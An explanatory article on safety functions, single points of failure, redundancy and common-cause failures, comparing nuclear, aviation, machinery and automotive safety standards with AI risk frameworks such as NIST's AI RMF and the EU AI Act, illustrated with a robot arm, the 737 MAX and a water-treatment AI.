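# Single points of failure and redundancy in AI risk management standards

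## What are safety functions, single points of failure and redundancy?

A safety function is meant to bring a system to a safe state, or keep it there, when a hazard arises. A single point of failure is one component, person, supplier or assumption whose failure alone defeats a safety function. The usual defence is redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform the same function, so that it continues if one fails. Engineers worked these ideas out long before modern AI, and the rules for nuclear reactors, aircraft, industrial machines and cars restrict single points of failure. General frameworks for managing AI risk mostly mention redundancy as an option and leave the design to the developer.

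The difference matters once an AI system itself performs a safety function. Its developer then works under two sets of documents, one from safety engineering and one from AI governance. Their terms overlap but are not identical, and the documents range from statutes with penalties to reports that contain no requirements.

### A robot that stops for people

For example, a robot arm that lifts metal castings from a conveyor onto pallets may be strong enough to kill someone. A computer passes pictures from a camera above the arm to a neural network trained to recognise people. When the network detects a person within two metres of the arm, the computer signals a relay to cut power to the motors. The hazard is the moving arm, the safe state is an arm at rest, and the safety function is stopping the arm before it can hit anyone.

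A safety function always relates to a particular danger. The manufacturer Schneider Electric's guide to safety terms quotes the definition in IEC 61800-5-2, a standard for motor drives, which covers a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". The camera protects people from the swing of the arm, but a casting that slips from the gripper is a separate danger that needs its own safety function. If the factory also uses the pictures to count castings, the counting is not a safety function, because a wrong count causes an error in the stock list and injures nobody.

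Engineers identify the safety functions a machine needs through a hazard analysis, a study of how a system can cause harm and which failures lead to that harm. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introduction to the main cross-industry standard for electronic safety systems, puts inherently safe design ahead of adding safety functions. For example, a light, slow arm that could not hurt anyone would need no camera. If the arm has to be heavy and fast, the engineers specify what the safety function does and how reliably it must do it. IEC 61508 grades that reliability in four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

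### When one failure is enough

The robot's protection has the same form as the typical protection system in the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety: a sensor detects the unsafe condition, programmable electronics process the signal, and relays and actuators put the machine into a safe state. If there is only one of each, every component is a single point of failure. For example, grease could cover the lens, the relay's contacts could weld together and leave the power on, or the network could miss a worker crouching behind a pallet.

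That last failure is unusual by engineering standards because nothing has broken. The camera delivers a clear picture and the computer runs its program correctly, but the answer is wrong. In the ILO's typical system, a diagnostic device triggers a second switch-off. Such a device can detect a dead camera, but it may not detect a fault when a network wrongly reports, with high confidence, that the floor is empty.

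A person, a supplier or an assumption can also be a single point of failure. One technician sets the two-metre limit and may set it wrongly. One supplier sends updates to the network. The limit also depends on an assumption about how fast people move. If the arm takes a second to halt, two metres is enough for someone walking at 1.6 metres per second but not for someone running at four.

The factory could add redundancy by buying a second camera, computer and relay. Electropedia's *redundancy* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as "provision of more than one means for performing a function". Engineers call each chain from sensor to relay a channel. If either channel can stop the arm alone, one can fail and the other still protects the worker. A manager might prefer to require both channels to agree before the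 arm stops, because this reduces false alarms. But then a miss by either channel keeps the arm moving, so the factory has doubled its single points of failure.

Even the better arrangement works only as long as the channels do not fail together. Steam from a burst pipe can blind both cameras, and two copies of one network can overlook the same crouching worker. These are common-cause failures, in which several redundant parts fail from one shared cause. The definition in Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) covers items "which would otherwise be considered independent of one another". Such failures are easy to miss because the drawings show two channels and the calculations count them as two. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*, a textbook chapter, lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and poor maintenance among the typical shared causes. It treats the result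 as a new single point of failure and warns that classical reliability models can dangerously underestimate the risk.

The usual answer is diversity, which means redundancy whose members differ in design, data or technology, so that they are less likely to fail together. Electropedia's definition of *diverse redundancy* (2015) refers to "different designs or resources". The factory could install a laser scanner in place of the second camera. The scanner measures distance with its own light, so darkness does not affect it, and it needs no training on what a person looks like. Steam might still interfere with both devices. And if the camera and scanner switch the same relay, that relay remains a single point of failure.

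### Fail-safe design and what remains

A fail-safe system is designed so that a failure leads to a safe state, such as a stop. Suppose the robot's relay passes power only while it receives a steady "all clear" signal. A cut cable or a crashed computer then stops the arm, even with a single channel. This protects against failures that interrupt the signal, but not against a false "all clear".

What counts as safe also depends on the application, and a note in Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015) calls for the safe conditions to be defined for each one. For example, cutting all power to the robot drops the casting on anyone below if the gripper holds it by electromagnet, and freezing the arm keeps a person trapped if it has already pinned them against the conveyor.

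Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. The robot with a camera, a scanner, separate relays and a fail-safe signal still has some, because both channels can fail in the same hour, or a visitor can run toward it too fast for it to stop in time. No design eliminates risk entirely, so somebody has to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

### Two meanings of "override"

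In AI governance, an override is a human disregarding, reversing or stopping what an AI system does. An override removes a hazard when, for example, a supervisor sees the arm swinging towards a colleague whom the network has failed to detect and hits the stop button.

A safety bypass, in the sense often used in factories, is a human switching off or suspending a safety function. Suppose the network keeps stopping the line because of shadows and the shift is behind on its quota, so a technician switches the vision system off. This creates a hazard because the arm now runs with nothing to detect people.

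Overriding an AI system and defeating a safety function are easy to tell apart when the AI runs the machine and a separate device protects people from it. When the AI is the protection, one action can do both. Suppose the network correctly reports a person, the arm stops, and an operator who sees nobody restarts it. The operator has overruled an AI system, as many governance documents would want a human to be able to do, but has also defeated a safety function. A clause that grants a general power to override AI outputs therefore needs closer review wherever the output is a stop. It helps to ask whether the override moves the machine towards the safe state or away from it.

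### How far a document binds

A statute binds everyone in its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. The EU AI Act of 2024, the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 are all statutes. The AI Act gives some duties to the provider, which develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market, and others to the deployer, which uses the system. In the example, the firm that sells the vision system is the provider and the factory is the deployer.

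A standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, but a law or contract that refers to it can, according to the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), the two large international standards bodies. The foreword to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft revision of the definitions in IEC 61508 that also adds terms for AI software, describes IEC publications as recommendations for international use. A factory can make IEC 61508 binding on its supplier by writing the standard into the purchase contract.

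A harmonised standard is a European standard that has legal effect once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow it are then presumed to comply with the law. A maker can take another route, but must then do the extra work of showing that its product meets the legal requirements.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard. An auditor can certify a company against it, based on how the company organises its work on AI. Certification is evidence that the robot's maker has a process for dealing with risk, but it does not involve testing whether the arm stops.

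Guidance carries even less force. ISO and IEC have published guidance on AI risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and on impact assessments (ISO/IEC 42005), which are documented studies of how an AI system could affect people, groups and society. The best-known American text is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which is now revising it. NIST says the suggestions in the accompanying Playbook are voluntary and organisations can use as many or as few as suit them. The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but a company that signs it makes a public commitment.

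Technical reports rank lowest among ISO/IEC document types because ISO/IEC do not allow them to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, only information. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 document on functional safety and AI systems, is a technical report, so nobody can conform to it or violate it.

### "Shall", "should", "may" and "can"

Within a standard, the force of a sentence depends on its verb. ISO and IEC give each of four verbs a single meaning, here applied to the robot:

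| Verb | Meaning | Example | Can a maker with one channel claim conformity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall | requirement | The system shall have a second stopping channel. | No |
| should | recommendation | The system should have a second stopping channel. | Yes |
| may | permission | The system may have a second stopping channel. | Yes |
| can | possibility | A second stopping channel can prevent accidents. | Yes |

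Only the first row restricts the design. "Should" marks one option as particularly suitable without ruling out others. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, urged committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and suggested that it may be better to drop it if it is not.

Standards bodies enforce the distinction between "may" and "can". "May" grants permission, which a definition should not do, so in 2016 an IEC editor replaced it with "can" in the vocabulary's note on redundancy. The corrected note reads that the additional means "can" be intentionally different.

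The force of "shall" depends on the document. A company that ignores a "shall" in an EU statute breaks the law, while one that ignores a "shall" in a voluntary standard only loses the right to claim conformity. ISO and IEC don't use "must" for their own requirements, reserving it for outside constraints such as national law or the laws of nature.

Another ISO/IEC drafting rule is that requirements should, wherever possible, specify performance and leave the design open. In ISO/IEC's example of a table, a clause requiring four wooden legs prescribes a design, while a clause on stability and strength prescribes performance. For the robot, "the system shall have two stopping channels" prescribes a design, while "no single fault shall prevent the arm from stopping" prescribes performance. The performance version is no weaker. It prohibits single points of failure and lets the maker decide how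 to remove them. A maker may therefore have to provide redundancy even if the standard never mentions it. The same rules exclude unverifiable wording such as "sufficiently strong", and a clause requiring "adequate redundancy" would face the same objection.

### The main documents

| Document | Issuer | Kind | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (2024) | European Union | Statute | Binding |
| Machinery Regulation (2023) | European Union | Statute | Binding from January 2027 |
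| Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | California | Statute | Binding |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | European Commission | Code of practice | Voluntary |
| IEC 61508 (2010 edition) | IEC | International standard | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | ISO and IEC | Certifiable management-system standard | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | ISO and IEC | Guidance on risk management | Voluntary |
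| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | ISO and IEC | Guidance on impact assessment | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | ISO and IEC | Technical report | Information only |
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | NIST | Guidance | Voluntary |

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that has federal agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the legal definition did not change. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The federal term therefore has a much wider meaning than "superintelligence" in writing on AI safety, where the word means AI that far exceeds human ability. "AI" here covers both "artificial intelligence" and the federal term "super intelligence".

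The new name appears in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The bulletin introduces a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm's summary mostly describes what banks "may" do. For example, a bank may document and test how it would detect, contain and suspend a failure in its more autonomous systems. A bank that does none of this testing doesn't break any rule in the framework, but its examiner could still ask why.

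## What does a rule against single points of failure look like?

Nuclear regulation gives the operator far less discretion than bank supervision does. In the United States, the system that shuts a reactor down in an emergency must have enough redundancy and independence that "no single failure results in loss of the protection function", a requirement engineers call the single-failure criterion. A similar rule covers airliners, but only for failures that would cause the worst accidents. The standards for industrial equipment, cars and machinery mostly require more protection against single failures as the possible harm grows, and a system with a single channel can qualify for some quite demanding uses.

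### Reactors

The criterion is part of a federal regulation, which CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* reproduces as it stood in August 2026. The regulation defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety functions. If one occurrence disables several components, they count as one failure. So if two emergency pumps are in the same room and a burst pipe would flood both, a designer can't treat the second as a backup.

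To apply the criterion, the designer assumes an accident, such as a broken coolant pipe, and then adds the worst single failure among the equipment that has to respond. The safety systems must still do their job. Course notes from a university Department of Nuclear Science and Engineering describe the goal as high reliability "without quantifying it", and add that searching for the worst failure helps engineers understand the system. The method needs no failure statistics, which suits a new design that has none. But it ignores likelihood. A valve that sticks once in a million years counts the same as one that sticks every winter, and a design can pass even if two of its components are quite likely to fail independently at the same time.

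The criterion also covers maintenance. Taking a channel out of service must not reduce redundancy below the required minimum, unless the operator can show in another way that the system remains reliable enough. Many reactors therefore have four channels and shut down when any two of them detect danger. If a technician is testing one channel and another fails, the remaining two can still shut the reactor down. Because shutdown requires two channels, a false alarm in only one doesn't trigger it.

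Other criteria in the regulation cover fail-safe design and separation. The protection system must go to a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power, and it must still provide adequate protection if the ordinary control system fails. Protection channels need diversity only "to the extent practical". The requirement is stricter for controlling the nuclear reaction itself, for which a plant must have two independent systems "of different design principles". One must use control rods, and in many reactors the other adds boron to the cooling water.

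Even this regulation has gaps. Its introduction, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" as an issue still to be resolved. These would include a design mistake repeated in every channel. The regulation also allows some shared parts. Two physically independent circuits must connect the plant to the grid, but both may run through one switchyard. The plant's own emergency supplies cover the loss of that switchyard. In case the grid connection and the emergency supplies both fail, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines an alternate power source that must have "minimum potential for common mode failure" with the other two.

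The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants deviate from the design criteria without an exemption. The comment period ran until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The commission's advisory committee on reactor safety (ACRS) noted in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) that applicants would still have to justify each deviation and maintain defence in depth. Defence in depth means independent, redundant layers of protection. A US definition in the legal database Lexaris rules out relying exclusively on any one layer, "no matter how robust". The committee supported the proposal but warned that dropping prescriptive requirements could introduce new vulnerabilities.

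### Airliners

For large aircraft, the ban depends on how bad the outcome would be. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule from the US aviation regulator, sorts failure conditions by severity and sets a limit for each. The rule expresses the limits in words, and the FAA's guidance attaches approximate numbers to them:

| Severity | Typical effect | Required probability | Per flight hour, at most | Single failure banned? |
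|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | No |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | No |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | Yes |

In the catastrophic row, the ban applies in addition to the probability limit, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by showing that a part fails less than once in a billion hours. In the other two rows, a single part may cause the failure if it does so rarely enough. Flight controls have an additional rule that the aircraft must be able to keep flying and land after almost any single failure.

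The line between hazardous and catastrophic failures therefore matters a lot, but it is not sharp. A hazardous failure is one that causes a "small number" of deaths, which the FAA had proposed to define in a note as one death. Boeing, Airbus and others objected that this was too restrictive. The FAA dropped the note and will continue to accept manufacturers' own interpretations, which have varied with the size of the aircraft and the fleet.

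The ban also excludes some single failures because other rules cover them. For example, an engine rotor can burst and throw fragments through the fuselage, and a spare engine would not stop them.

The 2024 rule also restricts failures that go unnoticed, which the FAA calls latent failures. If one of two channels fails silently, the aircraft flies on normally, but the remaining channel becomes a single point of failure. Where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that further fault tolerance is impractical, that the hidden failures have a combined probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and that once one has occurred, the chance of catastrophe is still remote (at most 10⁻⁵ per hour). A design exactly at both limits would have a catastrophe rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is ten times the general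 limit, so the manufacturer has to do better on at least one of the two.

European regulators use "redundancy" in their version of this clause. The FAA wanted a rule about performance, so it chose "fault tolerance" because people could read "redundancy" as prescribing a design.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A ban that depends on severity works only if somebody judges the severity correctly. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when the wing appeared to meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

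In October 2018, one of these sensors on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

In its hazard assessment, Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". At the time, the ban on catastrophic single failures was in FAA guidance rather than the text of the general systems rule, but it also depended on how severe a failure was rated. Boeing later increased the tail movement MCAS could command from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation, but the rating stayed the same. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that the reliance on one sensor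 had met all certification requirements. The approval was based on incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined those assumptions in a 2019 report. To check the rating, Boeing had put pilots in a simulator and moved the tail unexpectedly, but it had not simulated the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the same bad reading also set off a vibrating control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. This was a common-cause failure, because one sensor fault both activated MCAS and made the job much harder for the pilots, whom Boeing was counting on as the backup.

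The FAA's 2020 order returning the aircraft to service required software that compares the two sensors' readings and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ too much. Requiring the sensors to agree makes the aircraft safer because the greater danger with MCAS was an unneeded activation. The same requirement was a mistake for the palletising robot, where the danger was a missed stop.

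### IEC 61508: when one channel is enough

IEC 61508 has no general ban on single channels. It sets a numerical target for each safety integrity level. For a safety function that has to act at most once a year, the target is the probability that it fails when needed. For one that has to act more often, or continuously, the target is the rate of dangerous failures per hour:

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
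|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The hardware must meet an architectural limit as well as a numerical failure target, because the failure data used to calculate the number can be wrong. The limit depends partly on hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of faults the system can suffer and still perform the safety function. It is 0 for a single channel and 1 for a pair in which either channel can act alone.

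The safe failure fraction is the share of all failures that are either harmless or caught by the system's self-diagnosis:

safe failure fraction = (safe failures + detected dangerous failures) / all failures

Detected failures count in the system's favour because it can respond to them, for example by stopping the machine. The standard has separate tables for simple components, such as relays, and for complex ones, such as microprocessors, whose behaviour under fault nobody can fully predict. This is the table for complex components in the 2010 edition:

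| Safe failure fraction | Fault tolerance 0 | Fault tolerance 1 | Fault tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Suppose a channel has 20 failures per million hours. Four are safe, 14 are dangerous but detected, and two are dangerous and undetected. The safe failure fraction is 18/20, or 90%, so the table allows this single channel up to SIL 2. Without self-diagnosis, the 14 detected failures would go undetected, the fraction would fall to 20%, and the table would not allow the channel to be used alone at any level. With a fraction of 99%, a single channel can reach SIL 3, but SIL 4 always requires a second channel.

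A well-known weakness of the fraction is that a component can improve its score by failing more often, provided the extra failures are safe. If the channel had 184 safe failures per million hours instead of four, its fraction would rise to 99% and the table would allow SIL 3, even though the channel would have as many undetected dangerous failures as before. It would still not meet the numerical target for SIL 3. The 2010 edition stopped designers from counting failures that have no effect on the function, and it added an alternative route based on reliability data from the field. That route generally requires a fault tolerance of 1 for SIL 3 and 2 for SIL 4.

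### How much a second channel helps

Suppose the same channel shuts down a chemical process if the pressure gets too high. That happens less than once a year, and a technician tests the channel once a year. The channel's rate of undetected dangerous failures, λ, is still two per million hours (2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour), and the time between tests, T, is 8,760 hours.

Right after a test the channel works. The chance that it has since failed grows steadily to about λT by the next test, so the average over the year is half of that:

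one channel: λT/2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻³

With two independent channels, either of which can shut the process down, both must have failed. The chance of that at time t is about (λt)², which averages out to:

independent pair: (λT)²/3 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴

The pair is about 86 times better than the single channel. But this assumes that the channels never fail together. The usual correction is the beta factor, β, the fraction of failures that hit both channels at once. Those failures behave like failures of a single channel, so the formula gets a second term:

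pair with common causes: ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

| Arrangement | Probability of failure when needed | Level by this measure |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Independent pair | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Pair, β = 10% | 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3, barely |
| Pair, β = 20% | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |

When β is 10%, the second channel makes the system only about nine times safer, and common causes account for over 90% of the remaining risk. Above roughly 10.5%, the pair drops back to SIL 2, the level the plant had with one channel. In this simple model, adding a third channel at a β of 10% lowers the probability of failure only from 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁴. Reducing β to 2% would lower it to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ without a third channel.

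Much therefore depends on the beta factor, which is hard to measure because common-cause failures are rare. IEC 61508 includes a checklist that awards points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies and staff training, and converts the score into a beta factor of between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. The 20% in the table is above that range, but it is less clearly too high for two AI models trained on similar data.

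The formulas also leave out repair time and apply only when demands are rare. A robot's person detector may have to act every day, so its target is set in dangerous failures per hour. At 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the channel that reached SIL 2 in the chemical plant would reach only SIL 1 on the robot.

### Cars and machinery

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, treats single points of failure as a budget. It grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D (ASIL stands for automotive safety integrity level), based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. A fault counts against the budget if it can directly cause the hazard because no safety mechanism covers it, or because the mechanism misses it:

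single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of uncovered and missed faults / rate of all faults in safety-related hardware)

A companion metric covers latent faults, the hidden kind that also concerns the FAA.

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | No target | No target |
| ASIL B | 90% or more (recommended) | 60% or more (recommended) |
| ASIL C | 97% or more | 80% or more (recommended) |
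| ASIL D | 99% or more | 90% or more |

Even at ASIL D, up to 1% of the hardware's failure rate may come from faults that defeat the protection on their own. For a steering controller with one fault per million hours, that allows one such fault per 100 million hours. An aircraft manufacturer could not accept a single fault that causes a catastrophic failure, however small its share of the failure rate.

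ISO 13849, for machinery, comes closer to a ban. It describes five architecture categories by what happens after a fault:

| Category | Effect of a single fault |
|---|---|
| B | Can defeat the safety function |
| 1 | Can defeat it, but well-tried components make this less likely |
| 2 | Can defeat it until the next automatic check |
| 3 | Does not defeat it, but undetected faults can build up and do so |
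| 4 | Does not defeat it, and neither does a build-up of undetected faults |

Categories 3 and 4 of ISO 13849 set a performance requirement that rules out single points of failure. They usually need two channels, and the design must score at least 65 out of 100 on a list of measures against common-cause failures. But the standard does not require these categories for every serious hazard. It grades designs in performance levels from a to e, and a category 2 design with good components and checks can reach level d, the second highest.

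Standards for particular machines can close that gap. The 2011 edition of ISO's safety standard for industrial robots, since replaced, required both level d and category 3 unless a risk assessment supported something else. A robot with one camera, one computer and one relay would not have met that default, no matter how good its self-diagnosis was.

### Why software has no failure rate

All these numbers are for hardware that fails at random. Relays wear out and radiation corrupts memory chips, and a manufacturer can estimate how often by observing thousands of identical parts. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the software receives an input that triggers it. Engineers call such failures systematic. Only a change to the design, documentation or similar factors can eliminate their cause, according to ISO 26262 as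 quoted in Khlaaf (2023), *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*.

Copying the software into a second channel therefore adds no protection. Two identical copies correspond to β = 100% in the formula for the pair, which gives 8.8 × 10⁻³, the same result as for one channel.

Because software has no reliable failure rate to put into the formulas, the standards regulate how people write and check it. IEC 61508 recommends more demanding design and testing techniques at higher SILs. Aviation uses development assurance levels. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes these as degrees of rigour in finding and correcting development errors. The aviation guidelines intentionally do not use failure probabilities for software. The worse the possible outcome, the lower the permitted failure rate for hardware and the stricter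 the process for software.

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 give limited credit for diversity. Under IEC 61508, two sufficiently independent elements that each qualify for SIL 2 for systematic faults can together qualify for SIL 3, but the designer can't combine elements again to reach SIL 4. ISO 26262 lets a developer meet an ASIL D requirement with two independent elements, each developed to ASIL B. In both cases, the developer has to show that the elements are independent.

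A strict process also can't make up for a wrong requirement. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX did what its specification called for, so checking the code more thoroughly against that specification would have found no errors.

Machine learning makes it harder to keep numerical targets separate from requirements on the development process. Khlaaf argues that techniques built for random hardware failures are unsuitable for AI because they don't reveal the design problems that cause systematic failures. Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a development assurance level and a numerical target for machine-learned components. A fixed model always gives the same answer to the same input, but its inputs vary unpredictably in service, so engineers can at least define a long-run rate of wrong answers.

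## Do general AI risk frameworks require redundancy?

General AI risk frameworks mostly do not require redundancy. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the ISO/IEC standards on AI management and the EU AI Act all deal with failures, and some mention redundancy or backups, but none bans single points of failure or requires a second channel. Even under the AI Act, the only one of these texts that is law, a high-risk AI system "shall" be as resilient as possible but "may" achieve robustness through redundancy.

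Suppose a water company uses an AI system to analyse sensor readings from its treated water. When the system detects contamination, it closes the valve between the plant and the town. The hazard is contaminated water reaching people's homes. The safe state is a closed valve, because tanks in the town hold enough water for several hours. The company still owns an older alarm that can close the valve whenever a reading crosses a fixed limit.

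### NIST's clause on switching off an AI system

NIST divides its framework into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and each function into numbered outcomes. The outcomes describe a well-run organisation in the present tense, so mechanisms "are in place" and a system "is evaluated", without using "shall" or "should". *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists the outcomes, adds that the actions are not a checklist and that some organisations may choose only some of the categories. A company could therefore skip the outcomes on failure and still truthfully say that it uses the framework.

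MANAGE 2.4 is the outcome closest to redundancy. Under it, mechanisms "are in place and applied" to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results don't fit their intended use, and people understand their responsibilities for doing so. The water company would need a way to take its AI system out of service and someone with the authority to do it, but it would not need anything to replace the system.

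Only the Playbook mentions replacements. Its chapter on NIST's *Manage* function gives examples of when a shutdown may be necessary, such as when risks exceed the organisation's tolerance or when monitoring reveals an impending risk that nobody can fix in time. Removing a system safely "requires standard protocols", and these protocols "can involve redundant or backup systems". So even in this voluntary text, NIST describes the protocols as required but redundancy only as something they might include.

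For MANAGE 2.4, the Playbook also suggests regularly reviewing the procedures for taking a system out of use, including any plans for redundant or backup systems. Another suggestion is to study the upstream and downstream consequences of deactivation. At the water plant, for example, the valve might stay in its last position when the AI system is turned off, and a laboratory that takes samples in response to the system's alerts might stop taking them. Other suggestions are to set thresholds for deactivation in advance, to preserve evidence for investigators, and to decide what a repaired system must achieve before it returns to service.

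NIST calls superseding an AI system "bypassing" it. At the water plant, this is also a safety bypass in the factory sense, because the AI system protects against contamination. An operator who bypasses it removes that protection unless something else takes over.

### Standby backups and parallel channels

The Playbook describes the purpose of backups as continuity of "operational and/or business functionality". Making sure a safety function works when needed is a different aim and can lead to a different design.

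Suppose the AI system misses 1 contamination in 100 and the old alarm misses 1 in 20. The company could keep the old alarm on standby and turn it on only after deactivating the AI system, or it could run both all the time and let either one close the valve.

| Arrangement | Contaminations missed |
|---|---|
| AI system alone | 1 in 100 |
| Old alarm on standby | 1 in 100 while the AI system runs, 1 in 20 afterwards |
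| Both in parallel, independent failures | 1 in 2,000 |
| Both in parallel, half of the AI system's misses shared | About 1 in 190 |

The standby alarm keeps the plant running after a shutdown, but it doesn't catch contamination that the AI system misses while in service. The parallel arrangement protects against such misses. Both fit the Playbook's phrase "redundant or backup systems", so a company can follow the suggestion without making its safety function any more reliable.

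The last row shows the effect of a common cause. If half of the AI system's misses come from faulty sensors that also feed the old alarm, the second channel loses most of its benefit. Neither MANAGE 2.4 nor its Playbook text covers this problem. Where the framework mentions diversity, it means diversity of people. GOVERN 3.1, for example, calls for a team with varied backgrounds, disciplines and experience to inform decisions about risk. Such a team might well notice that both channels use the same sensors, but the outcome doesn't require it to check.

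A shutdown mechanism also depends on somebody noticing the failure. Under another outcome, MEASURE 2.4, organisations monitor an AI system's behaviour while it is in use. This helps if the system crashes or its accuracy drifts measurably. But if the system reports with high confidence that contaminated water is clean, its output looks normal, and the people monitoring it have no reason to shut it down. Only an independent source of information, such as a laboratory sample or the old alarm, can reveal the mistake.

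Some of the Playbook's other suggestions come closer to a second channel. Under MANAGE 2.2, NIST suggests business rules that "augment, limit or restrict AI system outputs" in certain contexts, and gives limiting the speed of autonomous vehicles as an example of a safety measure. The water company could adopt a rule that the valve closes whenever a reading crosses the fixed limit, whatever the AI system's output, so that the old alarm would in effect work in parallel with the AI system. The reading list for the same outcome includes Chaos Monkey, a Netflix tool that switches off servers at random to check that the service survives without them. This directly tests for single points of failure, but NIST only lists the tool and doesn't suggest using it.

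Under MANAGE 2.1, organisations take into account "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" along with the resources they need to manage risk. A non-AI alternative could be a good second channel because it is unlikely to share a model's blind spots. But an organisation can satisfy this outcome by considering such an alternative and then deciding to use only the AI.

### "Can fail safely"

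MEASURE 2.6 is more demanding. Before deployment, the organisation demonstrates that the AI system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its risk tolerance, and that the system "can fail safely", particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. Here "can" refers to the system's ability, so it does not make the clause optional as the Playbook's "can" does for redundancy. The metrics also cover response times when the system fails.

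An organisation that applied the MEASURE 2.6 outcome strictly would find many single points of failure. It would disconnect each sensor in turn, stop the computer, and feed the model readings unlike any in its training data. If the valve stayed open in any of these tests while contaminated water was flowing, the system would not have failed safely. Like a good performance requirement, the outcome leaves the remedy to the designer, who could add a channel or make the valve close when it stops receiving an "all clear" signal.

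But the organisation also sets its own risk tolerance under MAP 1.5, and MEASURE 2.6 doesn't list the failures that the system has to survive. A reactor designer has to assume the worst single failure, whereas the water company could test a power cut, see the valve close, and leave out the case in which the model is wrong. MANAGE 1.4 adds only that organisations document the residual risks (which NIST defines as "the sum of all unmitigated risks") to buyers and users. The organisation could list a single channel there as an accepted risk.

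### The planned profile for critical infrastructure

NIST may give water companies and similar operators more specific advice. In April 2026, it published a concept note for a profile, which is a version of the framework for a particular field. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists examples of AI systems with features that "can" improve their trustworthiness. The examples include robots and vehicles with several kinds of sensors, "redundant safety systems" and "deterministic fail-safe controllers", which always respond in the same way to the same input. This combination resembles the palletising robot with a camera, a scanner and a fail-safe relay, and it includes some diversity as well as redundancy.

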